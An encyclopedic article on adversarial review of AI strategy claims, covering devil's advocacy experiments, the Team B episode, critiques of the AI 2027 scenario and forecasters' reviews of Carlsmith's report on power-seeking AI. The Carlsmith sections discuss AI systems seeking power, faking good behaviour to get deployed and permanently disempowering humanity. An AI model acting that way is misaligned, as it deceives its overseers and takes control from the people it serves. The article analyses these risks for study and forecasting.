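# Adversarial review and red-teaming of AI strategy arguments

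## What is being tested, and by which methods

Adversarial review is any organized attempt to find flaws in an argument by people who are assigned to oppose it or who believe it is wrong. Armies and intelligence services have long used it to test their own plans. In the 2020s, people who make large claims about artificial intelligence, and the foundations that fund them, began using it too. They paid reviewers, ran prize contests, had skeptics work with worried experts, and accepted bets.

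The claims being tested, called strategic claims here, concern how AI will develop, what risks it brings or which actions would help, and large decisions rest on them. A typical one is that AI able to do most research will arrive within a few years, so funders should spend their safety money now. This combines a forecast about when such AI will arrive, a causal claim that a dollar spent before then lowers the danger more than a dollar spent afterward, and a value judgement that lowering this danger matters more than the other good the dollar could do. The recommendation depends on all three, so a critic may accept the forecast and still reject the advice, for instance because she expects research on today's systems to be useless for later ones.

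Skeptical arguments can be broken into separate claims in the same way. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the argument that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts from present harms, partly by driving hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that the talk caused the increase and think the arrival of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Even if the talk had caused it, the extra money could also have paid for work on present harms.

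Values probably account for less of the disagreement than one would guess. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted the arguments that optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast and concluded that the two groups differ mainly over causes and predictions, though guests on one podcast are a narrow sample. Still, people who disagree can often leave values out of what they test. In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on whether AI would manage feats such as writing Oscar-calibre screenplays. Their published terms (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) do not specify whether either man wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs well across about as wide a range of tasks as people do.

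### Why waiting does not settle the matter

People who make claims about AI strategy get very little quick feedback on them. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, and superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-range questions, built that record on similarly quick feedback.

Waiting to see what happens is a weak test of forecasts about AI catastrophe. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that by the end, the median worried participant put a 20% chance on AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median skeptic 0.12%. If the catastrophe happened, few or no people would be left to check the forecasts. If 2100 came without one, that outcome would have had a probability of 80% on the worried view and 99.88%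 on the skeptical view. Dividing the second probability by the first gives a likelihood ratio, a measure of how strongly an observation favours one view over another, of about 1.25. Someone who began undecided between the two views would be about 56% confident in the skeptics after waiting 77 years.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a security think tank at Georgetown University, argues that a single percentage for AI risk hides which question the person giving it was answering. Its example is a die that certainly has a star on one face and might have stars on three others. One in six is a reasonable answer to how confident one should be of rolling a star, but four in six is reasonable if the question is whether a star could come up. CSET argues that in AI risk, this kind of ignorance, like not knowing how many faces have stars, outweighs randomness.

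Definitions of existential catastrophe also vary. The term roughly means human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's prospects. The Forecasting Research Institute counted extinction, or a collapse in which world output stays under $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or population under one million for at least a million years, starting before 2100. A populous world under permanent tyranny would not qualify. Swoboda and colleagues note that the philosopher Toby Ord includes unrecoverable dystopias, but they prefer to limit the term to extinction. They also point to writers on both sides who use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. One commenter on the institute's summary thought extinction perhaps five times less probable than extremely bad outcomes in general, so two people's estimates could differ fivefold only because they define the term differently.

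People may also act on the claim. *AI 2027* is a scenario from the nonprofit AI Futures Project in which AI systems take over AI research and reach superintelligence within about a year. In a footnote, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, the project says it doesn't want the scenario to be a self-fulfilling prophecy: "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" If the scenario frightens governments into slowing AI development, the forecast will look wrong even if it was sound when the project made it. Something like this may already have happened on a small scale. Of six worried participants in the 2023 study who lowered their estimates, three credited the growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

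Reviewers therefore look for earlier evidence, especially on cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute. In the institute's example, a worried participant starts with a 25% chance of catastrophe and names an event that she thinks is 20% likely. Her estimate would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. Weighted by their probabilities, these two estimates average to 25%, as they must if her beliefs are consistent. The further apart they are, the more she stands to learn. Most of the study's questions resolve by 2030. The institute leaves open how much good forecasts about 2030 should increase trust in someone's forecasts about 2100.

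### Six ways of arranging opposition

Devil's advocacy means arguing against a position because a superior has assigned the role, whatever the advocate believes. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view, and psychologists have compared the two in experiments. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts how US intelligence officials tried to formalize the role in the mid-1970s but never decided to implement it.

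A red team's standing task is to attack an organisation's plans, estimates or arguments. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) warns against confusing it with a red cell, whose members play an adversary or an important stakeholder, for example in a wargame. The handbook acknowledges that formal teams take time to assemble and that events can move too fast for them, so much of its advice is for individuals who want to adopt red-teaming habits without forming a team.

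In AI, "red teaming" can mean criticizing an argument or testing a model, and the two are easily confused. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the term appears to come from US military exercises in which a red team played the enemy against a blue one. It later spread to information security and intelligence analysis. AI developers mostly use it in the security sense, for probing a model to see whether it will behave harmfully. AVID's *Red Teaming is a Critical Thinking Exercise* gives a similar working definition, structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems. A tester who breaks a model can show an output that others can usually try to reproduce, while someone who red-teams an argument can show only another argument. A company could probe a model for months without anyone examining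 its reasons for thinking the model safe enough to release.

A commissioned critique is a review that an argument's author or funder requests, often for a fee. *AI 2027* had something close to this. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, an outside group, FutureSearch, made independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue, and hundreds of people reviewed the text.

A criticism contest pays prizes for the best challenges to a stated view, and anyone can enter. *Announcing a contest* (2022) announced $100,000 in prizes for criticism of effective altruism, from fact-checks to philosophical critiques. The Future Fund, a grant-maker, ran a narrower contest on its own assumptions about the future of AI, with prizes from $15,000 to $1.5 million. The judges included a panel of superforecasters.

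In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on questions or tests that would show who is right. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes opposing scientists designing such tests together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term, according to *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk*, a post that also describes how the method might fail on AI existential risk. One side may join only to prove the other wrong, or both may rely so heavily on thought experiments that no test can decide between them. The post adds that in Kahneman's own example, the two parties had real experiments to argue over and still could not agree for eight years.

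Finally, people can make public bets, staking money or reputation on whether something will happen by a given date. Diego Basch has wagered $100 at even odds that AI will not reach *AI 2027*'s "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028, with a named third party as judge.

| Method | Who picks the critic | What earns the reward | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | The head of the group | Playing the part convincingly | A case against one plan, before the decision |
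| Red team | The organisation | Finding weaknesses its leaders missed | Weak assumptions, alternative plans |
| Commissioned critique | The author or funder | Careful work; usually the fee is the same whatever the verdict | A written review, sometimes a rival estimate |
| Criticism contest | Critics enter themselves; the organiser picks the judges | Persuading those judges | Many entries, a few winners |
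| Adversarial collaboration | An organiser, or the opponents | Settling on tests both sides call fair | Cruxes and a shared map of the dispute |
| Public bet | Anyone who accepts the terms | Being right by the deadline | A verdict on one narrow question |

Each of these rewards distorts the criticism a little. A paid reviewer may hope for another commission. A contest entrant has to persuade judges who may hold the view being criticized. A bettor needs a question that a third party can settle, which tends to rule out the most fundamental ones.

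### What a critic can deliver

The AI Futures Project offered $100 to anyone who found an error in *AI 2027*, at least $250 to anyone who changed its mind about a forecast enough that it would have written the scenario substantially differently, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. It also proposed bets with people who simply disagreed about a forecast. These offers reflect different kinds of contributions that critics can make. This section distinguishes four, with most examples drawn from the reactions to *AI 2027*.

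A critic can find a mistake of fact, logic or calculation. The AI Futures Project's timelines model let AI abilities grow superexponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Such a curve can reach infinity in a finite time. If each doubling takes a tenth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first, and the starting level hardly matters. Peter Johnson, an online critic, objected that on this model even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. In *AI 2027 media, reactions, criticism*, the project admitted that its implementation was "quick-and-dirty" and does not work for arbitrary starting points. It kept the superexponential trend, which it considers a real possibility, and said that a second model had shaped its views more.

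A critic can also point to something the argument leaves out. *My response to AI 2027* (2025) observes that the leading AI in the scenario gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly the same. Yet the scenario's infographic shows cancer and ageing cured by 2029 even in the pessimistic case, and such large medical advances should change what the defenders can do.

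Sometimes a critic weighs a known fact differently rather than offering a new one. Azeem Azhar, a technology writer, calculated that US tariffs could raise the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre by 15–17% or more, and worried that this might disrupt the timeline. The project accepted the figure but replied that the computing power behind the largest AI system grows about fourfold a year, and at that pace 17% is about six weeks of growth.

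Critics can also start from different assumptions. The skeptics in the 2023 study tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction improbable from the outset. The worried participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

Only the mistakes and the omissions are plainly errors. A critic can demonstrate a mistake without disputing any of the author's premises. An author who claims to have weighed what matters also has to weigh anything relevant that was omitted, even if the answer stays the same. Two careful people can agree on every fact and calculation but still disagree because they use different weights or starting points, and there is no agreed procedure for showing that either is wrong. These differences may account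 for most of the disagreement between the two sides.

Critics and defenders can disagree about how to classify an objection. Steve Newman, another critic, argued that *AI 2027* squeezes about a hundred years of unassisted progress into roughly one. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If 1% of the work stays at human pace, the whole can go at most 100 times faster. Newman expects at least one such bottleneck. Ryan Greenblatt answered, with the project's endorsement, that AIs better than the best human researchers would leave no human-paced part, and that the serious worry is scarce computing power for experiments. Newman and the project would therefore disagree about whether the forecast overlooked bottlenecks or considered them and found them small.

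### Exposed mistakes or restated beliefs

People who organise reviews expect reviewers to find mistakes that an author cannot see. *Resource for criticisms and red teaming*, a guide for would-be critics of effective altruism, starts from the view that people in the movement are "probably getting many things wrong" and that noticing these mistakes matters. Johnson's sloth supports the organisers' expectation, because hundreds of readers missed the flaw before publication and an outsider published it within weeks.

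Doubters reply that participants mostly restate what they already believed. Some blame the organisers. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* argues that the $100,000 competition took the movement's core assumptions as given and signalled to entrants that they should soften their criticism. The post still considers the contest worth holding, so long as nobody mistakes it for a deeper challenge to those assumptions. Others point to how little participants change their views. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that after eight weeks its two groups could summarise each other's arguments well but had "converged very little".

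These two bodies of evidence measure different things, which is partly why the dispute continues. A review can correct a dozen small errors without changing the final estimate when that estimate depends on its starting point rather than on the details corrected. People also change their estimates for reasons no critic gave them, like the three participants who were reassured by the new attention from policymakers. A lack of convergence is therefore decent evidence that errors were not what kept the groups apart, but only weak evidence that nobody found any. The institute suggests that explicit arguments, worldviews that are hard to put into words, and motives that have little to do with evidence kept them apart, but its study does not establish how much each contributed.

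## Devil's advocates and red teams before AI

The first devil's advocates worked for the Catholic Church. From 1587 the Church had someone argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that their miracles were frauds. It dropped the traditional post in 1983, but still asked the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against Mother Teresa, whom he had already called a fraud, when it considered her case. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). She suspects that Hitchens made the Church examine the evidence more carefully, even though it judged his argument irrelevant.

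Hitchens believed what he said, but researchers have spent decades testing whether someone who only plays the opponent can have the same effect. Their results are easy to misread because the studies measured different things. Some had judges rate the quality of a group's plan, others counted ideas or asked members how satisfied they were, and only a few set problems with a known right answer.

### Opposition in planning groups

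Management researchers usually compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry and consensus. In dialectical inquiry, the assigned opponent attacks the group's proposal and also offers a rival one. Consensus groups have no assigned opponent and talk until they agree.

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry and consensus in groups that analysed a business case. Judges rated the groups' assumptions and plans, and members answered a questionnaire about how they felt about the process. Opposition seems to have improved the plans. Schweiger and Sandberg wrote in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (1989) that, in research up to then, groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry had made better strategic decisions than consensus groups. But members of the 1986 groups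 were less satisfied when the procedure involved more conflict.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison with upwardly mobile middle managers. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy again produced better decisions than consensus, with no difference between the two. Managers who had faced opposition said they had reconsidered their own assumptions more, but they were less willing to accept their group's decision. That reluctance matters because a company needs the same managers to carry out the plan.

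A high rating from judges does not show that a plan would have worked. In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko (1991) tried to avoid this problem by replacing the business case with a computer game in which groups ran a company. Sixteen groups of four students and eight groups of four managers took part, which left only two groups of managers for each of the three procedures and a control. The groups using dialectical inquiry spent more on factories and research, which Chanin and Simko counted as better long-term planning. Their measure is weaker than it looks, because a company can also spend too much on factories. Participants preferred both kinds of opposition over consensus, the reverse of the 1986 result, and found the debates in dialectical inquiry exhilarating.

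It is also unclear which kind of opposition is better. In Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, 25 groups worked on a complicated planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry but took longer to finish.

Schwenk combined the results of many experiments on devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. He found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not, as De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report. The experiments usually compared devil's advocacy with what *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* calls the expert approach, in which managers base decisions on their staff experts' analyses and proposals. The finding suggests that some opposition is better than none, but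 it doesn't show that someone playing devil's advocate is as useful as someone who really disagrees.

### Assigned opponents and real ones

Nemeth had doubted devil's advocates for years when she began testing them in 1998. She seated people in groups of four, separated them with partitions and had them discuss a personal injury case by computer. Each participant thought the messages came from the other three, but the computer supplied them all. The groups had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, in bands ranging from $1 to $75,000 at the bottom to over $525,000 at the top. Everyone favoured less than $150,000.

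For some participants, all three of the others agreed with them. For the rest, one of the three argued for high compensation, either out of apparent conviction or because the experimenter had asked that person to play devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter made the same arguments, word for word. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate thought up more arguments for the position they already held, even though a devil's advocate is meant to make people less one-sided.

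One explanation is that the participants were reasoning well. A sensible person's sincere opinion that the sum should be higher is slight evidence that it should be, while an actor's lines are not. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) casts some doubt on this explanation. In the study, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed dissenting comments from a script. The accomplice played a sincere dissenter in some groups and a devil's advocate in the others. The devil's advocate's own view was either unknown, known to be the opposite of what she argued, or known to be the same.

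Only sincere dissent led participants to suggest more solutions afterward, and more creative ones. None of the three kinds of devil's advocate made a significant difference, even when everybody knew that the advocate believed her own arguments. Asking her to play the role was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth guesses that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they can't change her mind.

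These experiments measured thoughts and solutions, not whether anyone reached a better decision, and a personal injury award has no agreed right answer. A real believer may also know the subject better than a colleague assigned the role. The scripts held that knowledge fixed, so the experiments could understate the believer's advantage.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, compared how well real disagreement and a devil's advocate reduce a group's tendency to look mainly for information that supports its favoured option. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option, in others one disagreed, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement reduced the bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made groups less confident.

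Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether disagreement also leads to right answers. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, they asked groups of three students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each rival had four good and six bad. In most groups, the researchers divided this information so that members had to pool what they knew to get the answer right. Each member knew three good and three bad points about the best candidate, but four good and only two bad points about each rival.

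| Views before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Someone who is wrong can therefore help a group reach the right answer, but a dissenter who is right helps far more. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that began in agreement. The gap between 7% and 26% is only just statistically significant, though, and a well-known 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus found no such benefit.

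The pilot experiment had no devil's advocate, so it can't show that an assigned opponent would have done worse. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues accept that devil's advocacy improves group decisions, but they suggest that the improvement might come from the structure it gives a discussion rather than from the dissent.

### Team B

The best-known red team in American intelligence began because the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of advisers, thought official estimates understated the progress of Soviet weapons. US intelligence agencies jointly wrote these National Intelligence Estimates, and the one on Soviet strategic forces could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending. In August 1975 the board's chairman proposed to President Ford that a second group analyse the same evidence.

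According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the board off by asking it to examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and repeated its request in April 1976. By then George Bush had replaced Colby. His top analysts argued against the experiment, according to Military Wiki's *Team B*, but he checked with the White House and approved it in May.

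Team B consisted of sixteen outside experts in three panels. One studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, another the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the third Soviet policy and objectives. Members of the advisory board, which had already decided that the estimates were too low, took an active role in choosing the experts. Richard Pipes, a Harvard professor, led the objectives panel. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that in August he met a group including Paul Wolfowitz and several generals, and hoped to recruit Paul Nitze. Militarist Monitor, a site critical of the exercise, reports in *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* that Paul Warnke, an arms control official, later complained that everyone on the panel had made a career of alarm about the Soviet Union.

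The panels and the agencies worked mostly apart, then met for three formal confrontations. The objectives panel concluded that the Soviet Union was trying to surpass the United States and was building forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. The panel believed the official analysts had missed this because they judged Soviet forces by an American idea, mutual assured destruction, which holds that neither side can win because each can destroy the other. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which is sympathetic to Team B, adds that the analysts tended to assess each Soviet weapons programme in isolation.

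Two years later the Senate committee agreed that outside review was legitimate and that Team B had made some valid criticisms. But it found that the choice of members had "predetermined" the objectives panel's conclusion. The panel had also spent much of its effort attacking old estimates, although its job was to write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents.

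Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought the complaint about membership missed the point. The exercise was meant to find out why earlier estimates had misled people, so he thought it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. Senator Malcolm Wallop objected that nobody could judge the quality of the two sides' work without asking which side was right, which the committee had deliberately avoided. In his account, official estimators had predicted first that the Soviets would not build as many missiles as the Americans, then that they would not go far beyond the American number, and had been wrong both times.

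Moynihan's defence works for the panel's criticisms of the old estimates. Others can check whether an analyst ignored a Soviet military textbook, whatever the critic's motive for looking. But the defence doesn't work for the panel's own conclusion about Soviet aims. Suppose a president thinks it 20% likely that the Soviets are seeking a war-winning force. If independent experts are four times as likely to issue an alarming report when this is true as when it is false, such a report should raise his estimate to 50%. If the sponsors chose experts who would have issued an alarming report either way, his estimate should stay at 20%. A president who mistakes experts chosen for their views for independent ones becomes too confident, even if the experts turn out to be right.

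It is hard to tell, even with hindsight, whether Team B was right about Soviet aims. The Soviet Union never fought a nuclear war with the United States, but its leaders may have wanted to win one and been deterred, or they may never have wanted one. Moynihan noted that within about a year, official Washington went from treating Team B's view as heresy to treating it as respectable. This is weak evidence that the view was correct, because details had leaked to the press and the leaks could have shifted opinion. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a commentary from the agency's files, calls the charge that intelligence consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic". But it accepts the panel's central complaint that analysts did too little to understand how the Russians thought.

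The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence viewed the other two panels more favorably. It found "mutual give-and-take" between them and the agencies' analysts, and said that they had clearly made a constructive contribution. This is the best case here of a red team credited with improving an estimate, but the evidence is moderate at most. Committee staff read the documents and interviewed people on both sides, which is more scrutiny than most red teams receive, but they never checked whether the estimates became more accurate. It is hard to say why these panels did better. Their questions were narrower and more technical, and the committee did not accuse them of one-sided membership, so either could be the reason.

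### Techniques for analysts working alone

Intelligence agencies also teach analysts to challenge their own judgments, using step-by-step procedures called structured analytic techniques. In a popular one, the analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists several explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the one with the least evidence against it. This is supposed to stop her from collecting support for the explanation she already prefers.

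*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared two groups of analysts from the same cohort. One group had just been trained in this technique and was told to use it, while the other had neither the training nor the instruction. Both groups judged how probable several hypotheses were. The analysts using the technique were marginally less accurate, and their probabilities were less consistent with one another. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) cites a 2019 study by Whitesmith in which the technique failed to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

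Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, point out that the technique can depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, when some hypotheses start out much more probable than others. Suppose one explanation begins nine times as probable as its rival, and the only evidence is a report that would be twice as likely if the rival were true. An analyst who counts evidence against each explanation will prefer the rival, even though the original explanation is still four and a half times as probable by Bayes' theorem.

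Karvetski and Mandel note that earlier tests of the technique used numerical evidence that participants could treat as perfectly accurate, whereas real intelligence sources are often unreliable. The technique might do better on messier evidence, but its popularity isn't based on tests showing this. The evidence for statistical methods is stronger. Mandel and colleagues cite earlier research in which adjusting people's probability estimates to obey the rules of probability improved accuracy, and giving some people's judgements more weight in the average improved it further.

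### When assigned opposition helped

Assigning people to argue the opposing side has worked well when each member of a group knows something important that the others don't. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, such groups made better decisions with a devil's advocate than in free discussion. The groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal friction, which might make a good decision harder to carry out.

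Structured disagreement may also help a group draw on its most capable members. Schweiger and Sandberg compared each group's work with what its members produced alone. Groups using a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, while consensus groups did not.

A devil's advocate can help even when a group already has real dissenters. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two options over several rounds, to see whether they would keep backing a losing one. Groups were less inclined to do so when their members had disagreed from the start and they also used a devil's advocate. Nemeth's participants had held firmly to their views against a devil's advocate when everyone else in the group seemed to agree with them, so the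 role may work better when someone in the group already has doubts.

The middle managers whom Schweiger and colleagues studied made better and faster decisions as they gained experience with their procedure, and they came to like the process more. Consensus groups also improved with experience, so some of the gain probably came from learning to work together.

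## The commissioned reviews of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI risk, released a draft report on whether AI systems might permanently take power away from humanity. The later version, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), breaks the danger into six premises, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get about a 5% chance of such a takeover by 2070. Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the draft and later paid 21 superforecasters to go through the same premises. Nearly everyone gave probabilities for the same six premises, so readers can see which ones people disagree about, which is rarely possible in debates about AI risk.

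### Six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as engineering, hacking or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. Power helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence, so a system whose goals differ from what its makers intended could have a reason to seek it. His premises, all about the period before 2070, are:

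1. Timelines (65%): it will become possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith took this figure from his own forecast, which drew on other Open Philanthropy research. He did not argue for it in the report, and he invited readers to substitute their own.
2. Incentives (80%): people will have strong reasons to build them. Most of the other 20% covers a world in which collections of narrow, specialised systems do the work instead.
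3. Alignment difficulty (40%): it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many bad systems, and he thought that faking good behaviour to get released was a fairly specific thing for a system to do.
4. High-impact failures (65%): some deployed systems will seek power in ways that together cause over $1 trillion of damage. Smaller failures, known as warning shots, might lead people to fix the problem first.
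5. Disempowerment (40%): this will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. A trillion dollars is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, which is still very far from losing everything.
6. Catastrophe (95%): that loss will be an existential catastrophe, which for Carlsmith means a drastic fall in the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach.

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The 40% for disempowerment, for example, is conditional on misaligned AI having already done a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying conditional probabilities like these is correct, and 65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% comes to 5.1%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that break one of the premises, such as the accidental release of a system that nobody found attractive to deploy.

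Carlsmith (2021) asked readers not to put too much weight on his numbers. Replying to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that his overall risk estimate ranged from about 0.1% to 40% when he used low-end and high-end guesses. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood.

### Twelve reviewers

*Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) collects the twelve reviews whose writers agreed to make them public, with some of Carlsmith's replies. An academic economist wrote another review but kept it private. At least two of the reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Nate Soares, had already given input at earlier stages of the project, for which Carlsmith thanks them in the report's acknowledgements. Ten of the twelve public reviews appear below.

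| Reviewer | APS systems by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 | Main objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | The report needs a positive argument for instrumental convergence; permanent disempowerment is doubtful |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | Selecting for AI that doesn't seek power may be easy in practice |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | People can correct failures fairly easily unless AI improves very suddenly or deceives them for a long time |
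| David Wallace | 10% | 2% | Learning to build APS systems probably involves learning to understand their goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 2% | Warning shots will lead people to prevent the big failures |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | If AI did take over, perhaps humans should have given it power anyway |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% | Neglects aligned AI as a counterweight, and humans handing over power voluntarily |
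| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% | Asks how to avoid catastrophe instead of how to reach safety |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | Suitable warning shots may never come, and society would respond badly |
| Nate Soares | 85% | over 77% | Society would waste any warning shots; the six steps drag the total down |

Thorstad's total is about one in five million, so the highest estimate is nearly four million times the lowest. Of the twelve reviewers, seven gave lower estimates than Carlsmith and five gave higher ones. The median was just under 3%.

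The totals alone don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. Wallace, a philosopher, and the anonymous engineer both arrived at 2%, but they agreed on very little. Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of arriving by 2070, and gave trillion-dollar failures a 95% chance if the earlier premises held. The engineer gave 90% for the first premise and 10% for the second. If someone built an APS system tomorrow, Wallace's total would rise to about 17%, assuming his other figures stayed the same, while the engineer's would barely change.

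### Splitting the gap

The overall estimate from Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, was about 13 times lower than Carlsmith's. Each estimate is the product of the probabilities given to six premises, so dividing Carlsmith's probability by Garfinkel's for each premise gives six factors that multiply to the whole gap. The table does the same for the superforecasters, using the median forecast on each premise.

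| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Carlsmith ÷ Garfinkel | Superforecasters | Carlsmith ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 30% | 2.2 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% | 1.0 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 15% | 2.7 | 58% | 0.7 |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 25% | 2.6 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 5% | 8.0 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.3 | 40% | 2.4 |
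| Product | 5.1% | 0.4% | 12.7 | 0.2% | 24.6 |

Garfinkel differs from Carlsmith mainly on alignment difficulty, by a factor of 2.7, and on timelines, by a factor of 2.2, which together make a factor of nearly six. If Garfinkel adopted Carlsmith's estimate for alignment difficulty alone, his total would rise from 0.4% to 1.1%. Adopting Carlsmith's timelines estimate too would raise it to 2.3%. Their differences on the other premises are small but compound, since three factors of about 1.3 multiply to 2.2.

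Garfinkel's written objections fit this pattern. He doubted instrumental convergence as Carlsmith stated it, and he distrusted a popular analogy with evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Both doubts bear mostly on alignment difficulty. But the sizes of the factors depend partly on where Carlsmith divided the argument. For instance, Garfinkel also wanted more clarity about the role of planning, and a reviewer could count that doubt under either incentives or alignment difficulty.

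The philosopher Thorstad is a more extreme case. He assigned probabilities of 0.1% to alignment difficulty and 0.5% to disempowerment, which are 400 and 80 times lower than Carlsmith's. These two premises account for nearly all of the difference between their overall estimates, and Thorstad was more confident than Carlsmith about timelines.

### Where the superforecasters differed

Open Philanthropy paid for the second round of reviews through a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took it over after FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the fund, collapsed. The superforecasters first worked alone, then posted their forecasts on a shared platform, where they challenged one another and revised their forecasts. Other superforecasters also added their judgements. Good Judgment reopened the questions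 in May 2023 and took the median of everyone's last forecast.

*Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the superforecasters' answers with Carlsmith's own. They gave higher probabilities than he did to all of the first three premises, so they don't seem to have dismissed AI risk as science fiction. The product of their medians is a 42% chance that people will be able to build APS systems, will want to, and will find them hard to align, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Their medians for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, about one-fiftieth of his figure. They gave AI roughly a 10% chance of doing a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, but thought humanity would almost always keep control afterward. If they had agreed with Carlsmith only about disempowerment, the gap in the table would shrink from 25-fold to threefold.

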